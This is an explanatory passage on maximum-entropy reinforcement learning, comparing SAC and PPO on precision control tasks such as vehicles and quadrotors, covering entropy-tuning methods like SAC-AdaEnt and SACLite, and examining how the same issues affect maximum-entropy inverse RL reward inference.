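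When all episodes have the same length, a large loss of return also requires either a large α or a better policy that needs a lot of precision. The maximum-entropy policy maximizes return minus α times its divergence from uniform, so its return can fall short of another policy's by at most α times that other policy's divergence. For example, suppose α = 1 and a state leads either to a future worth 10 or to one worth 0. If the better future requires a precise step first, the two futures become equally likely only when that step leaves e⁻¹⁰ of the action range usable, or about one part in 22,000.

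In long tasks, the entropy lost through precise control adds up. If an agent must keep each of four continuous actions within a tenth of its range for 50 steps, it loses about 460 nats in total, without discounting. At α = 0.2, that equals 92 units of reward.

### Vehicles, quadrotors and standard benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues argue that many real control problems demand this kind of precision. They compared SAC (with α fixed at 0.2) and PPO (again without an entropy bonus) on six simulated tasks, using five random seeds for each.

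PPO did better on three tasks with complicated dynamics. In *Vehicle*, the agent steers and brakes a car with slipping tyres along a curved track at high speed. In *Quadrotor*, it sets the speeds of four rotors to follow a moving target, and in *Opencat*, it controls the eight leg joints of a small walking robot. SAC did better on the other three: *Acrobot*, where a two-link arm with one motor has to swing up and balance; *Obstacle2D*, where the agent has to get around a wall; and the one-legged *Hopper*.

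In a simplified version of the quadrotor task, where the agent controlled only total thrust and pitch, SAC quickly learned to fly. With four independent rotors, SAC failed every time, while PPO succeeded. If each action has to be equally precise, doubling the number of actions doubles the entropy lost to precise control. But the simplified version also held two rotors at zero thrust to stabilise the aircraft, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

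The researchers looked for that effect by training a second critic, a network that estimates the values of actions, alongside SAC's own. It learned from the same data but left out the entropy term, and SAC's policy never used it. They compared the two critics at a moment when the car was about to leave the track. The standard critic gave higher values to steering further away and driving on, because the states that followed allowed many different actions. The critic without entropy gave its highest value to braking and steering back, which PPO had also learned to do. In the quadrotor task, the standard critic gave high values to actions with too little thrust, and the aircraft lost height.

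The same distortion helped SAC elsewhere. In *Obstacle2D*, moving straight ahead brings the agent closer to the goal until it reaches a wall. The PPO agent stopped there, and its actions became steadily less varied, so it never found the way around. SAC's entropy bonus made the ends of the wall attractive enough for the agent to try. On Hopper, the SAC agent leaned further forward than its reward estimates justified at that stage of training, and this risky posture later led to faster hopping.

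These comparisons rest on a few selected states, and SAC and PPO differ in much more than the entropy bonus. A more direct test changes only how SAC uses entropy. In SAC-AdaEnt, the agent samples several actions in each state and compares their values under two critics, one with entropy and one without. If the values differ too much, the policy update uses the critic without entropy. The same change was also applied to soft Q-learning (SQL). The table shows the average return (higher is better) and its standard deviation.

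| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatically tuned α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| SQL | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,082 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| SQL-AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The change improved both algorithms on both difficult tasks, which supports the diagnosis, but the individual gains are less certain. If each average comes from five runs, as in the main comparison, SAC's gain on *Vehicle* could easily be due to chance, and its gain on *Quadrotor* is only suggestive. PPO's results appear only as learning curves, so the table can't show how much of the gap the change closed.

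### Choosing and adapting α

An engineer can run the same comparison in states where few actions succeed, such as the last moments before a typical crash. If a critic without entropy ranks the actions there differently from the standard critic, the entropy bonus is probably distorting the policy. The engineer can correct this by lowering α or, equivalently, multiplying all rewards by a constant greater than 1. Before training, the engineer can also make a rough check by adding up α ln(1/f) over the precise steps, where f is the usable fraction of the action range at each step, and comparing the total with the reward at stake.

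Agreement between the critics is weaker evidence because both evaluate the agent's current policy, which may not yet be precise enough to succeed. In the toy problem, an agent that still acts at random in the good state earns −17.9 there on average, so both critics assign a higher value to the bad half.

The measure of disagreement also matters. Zhang and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is insensitive to disagreement when all the values are large and have the same sign. If one critic gives two actions values of −100 and −90 and the other gives them −90 and −100, the critics rank the actions in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.994. First subtracting each critic's average value in the state would reveal the disagreement.

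*DIME* (2025) notes that a good value of α depends on the range of the rewards and the number of action dimensions. Most implementations of SAC therefore adjust α during training. The designer sets a target entropy, and α rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, α is then the Lagrange multiplier on a constraint that keeps the average entropy at or above the target. Multiplying the rewards by a constant then has no lasting effect, because α adapts to the new scale. To allow more precision, the designer has to lower the target.

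An entropy target is easier to interpret as a share of the action range. If an action lies between −1 and 1, a uniform distribution over a fraction f of that range has entropy ln(2f), so a target of −1.61 corresponds to a tenth of the range. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses a target of −1.8 for the whole policy of an underwater robot that follows pipelines. It also prevents α from falling below 0.018 so that the entropy bonus never disappears.

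Automatic tuning still applies one α to every state. A task may allow loose control most of the time and require precision in only a few states, and the average entropy is a poor measure of the policy's entropy in those states. This may be why tuning helped SAC on *Vehicle* but not on *Quadrotor*.

Changing the target over time can separate early exploration from the final policy, but it doesn't solve this problem. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target as training proceeds. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) proposes the opposite adjustment: whenever performance stops improving, it switches to a fixed α that makes the policy more random. That makes sense for an agent stuck because it has explored too little, like PPO at the wall, but it would make the policy worse in the toy problem.

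Another option is to keep the entropy term when updating the policy but leave it out of the values. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call this variant SACLite. Like PPO's usual entropy bonus, it doesn't reward the agent for reaching states where it can act randomly. In the toy problem with α = 1, SACLite would reduce the chance of choosing the bad half from 57% to about 12%.

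Yu and colleagues compared SACLite with ordinary SAC on a wide range of tasks, with nine seeds each. SAC did much worse than SACLite on two of four robot-arm tasks, pushing a box and picking one up. Those tasks don't end early, so termination bias cannot explain the difference. On a two-legged walking task that can end early, SAC learned at one point to do the splits and stay there, collecting entropy reward until the episode timed out. The two methods performed about equally well on four standard locomotion tasks, including Hopper.

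SACLite may also keep much of the robustness that people attribute to maximum-entropy RL. When Yu and colleagues added an L-shaped obstacle to a navigation task after training, SACLite averaged 9.68 and SAC averaged 9.46. The evidence comes from a single task, and they call it preliminary. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) also found that using entropy only in the policy update worked well across tasks and was easier to tune.

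Other results suggest that the entropy reward is useful if the algorithm handles it carefully. Choe and Kim (2025), in *Maximum Entropy SoftMax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, estimate the values of the task reward and future entropy separately, then use both. They report that this improved the performance and generalisation of PPO and a related algorithm.

### Does the failure carry over to inferred rewards?

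Maximum-entropy IRL fits the scale of the reward to the demonstrations. Suppose a demonstrator in the toy problem chooses the good half on 95% of trips and then never misses. Suppose also that the model's reward is correct up to an unknown factor θ, with α = 1 and no discounting. The log odds of the bad half are then ln 10 − 2θ, and matching the demonstrator's average reward requires θ ≈ 2.62. This is equivalent to training on the original reward with α = 0.38, well below the threshold. A demonstrator who chose the good half more often would lead to a higher θ and a lower effective α.

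This protection holds whenever the feature counts match exactly and the features can express the true reward. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies, so the entropy bonus cannot make the fitted policy worse than the demonstrator. This argument rests on the structure of the method, and none of the control experiments tested it.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives an example of how the scale of the inferred rewards adapts to the temperature (α). An expert always moves to the same one of two states, and the method infers a reward for each state. The smaller α is, the less the updates separate the two rewards, because a small difference already makes the model's choice nearly deterministic.

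The protection weakens when something keeps the weights small, such as an L1 penalty, which lets the model's averages differ from the observed ones by a set tolerance. With 500 demonstrations of the toy problem and a 5% failure probability, Dudík and colleagues' formula gives a tolerance of 6.1% of the feature's range. The reward ranges from −20 to 1, so the tolerance is about 1.28. The fitted θ is then 0.76, and the model predicts the bad half on 69% of trips, although the demonstrator chose it on 5%. The tolerance is this wide because the range includes the −20 outcome, which the demonstrator never experienced. Setting the tolerance in proportion to the feature's standard deviation in the demonstrations would make it much narrower.

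Fixing the scale in advance has a similar effect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies reward inference from several imperfect demonstrators. One of its baselines is a maximum-entropy method that fixes each demonstrator's level of randomness from a declared limit on how suboptimal that person is. The paper constructs datasets that determine the correct set of rewards almost exactly, yet the baseline's reward still makes the truly optimal policy look suboptimal by at least a constant amount. These datasets are worst cases designed for a proof, so they don't show that the error is common.

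The reward's scale can also be lost after fitting. If an engineer normalises the reward from the example back to θ = 1 and trains a new agent with α = 1, the agent chooses the bad half on 57% of trips, even though the original fit was perfect. The same can happen with the taxi study's costs in seconds. Anyone who trains an agent on an inferred reward therefore needs to keep the fitted scale or choose a new α.

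Coarse features cause errors even at the right scale. Suppose a driver's position varies around the centre of the lane with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres on narrow bridges and 1 metre on open roads. If the driver spends equal time on each and the only feature is the squared distance from the centre, the fitted model has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres everywhere. It predicts that the driver will be more than 0.3 metres off-centre on a bridge 67% of the time, when the true figure is 0.3%. A separate feature for bridges would fix this.

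*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Jaillet, 2022) addresses this by learning how random the demonstrator is in each state. It replaces the single α with a weight μ(s) that depends on the state's features, so the policy becomes proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/μ(s)). The paper compares this method with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on 1,832 taxi trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge, using 80% of the trips for fitting and the rest for testing. Weighting raised the average match with the drivers' routes from 87.6% to 89.3%, and the share of trips with at least a 90% match from 63.5% to 67.1%. The second gain is only about 13 test trips, but the log probability of the test trips also improved.

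Bui and colleagues also tested AIRL with the same weights on simulated robots. The average return rose from 158 to 1,562 on Walker2d and from 79,120 to 143,589 on a task where a humanoid has to stand up, but hardly changed on a simple reaching task. The Walker2d result varied a lot between runs, and a return of 158 suggests that ordinary AIRL had barely learned to walk. These results fit the idea that a single α limits imitation, but they do not show that the limit comes from states requiring precision, since the weights learned in a maze task allowed more randomness near the goal than elsewhere.

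The extra flexibility also makes the reward harder to interpret, because the ambiguity between α and the scale of the reward now arises separately in each state. A consistent choice may reflect a strong preference or a low μ(s).
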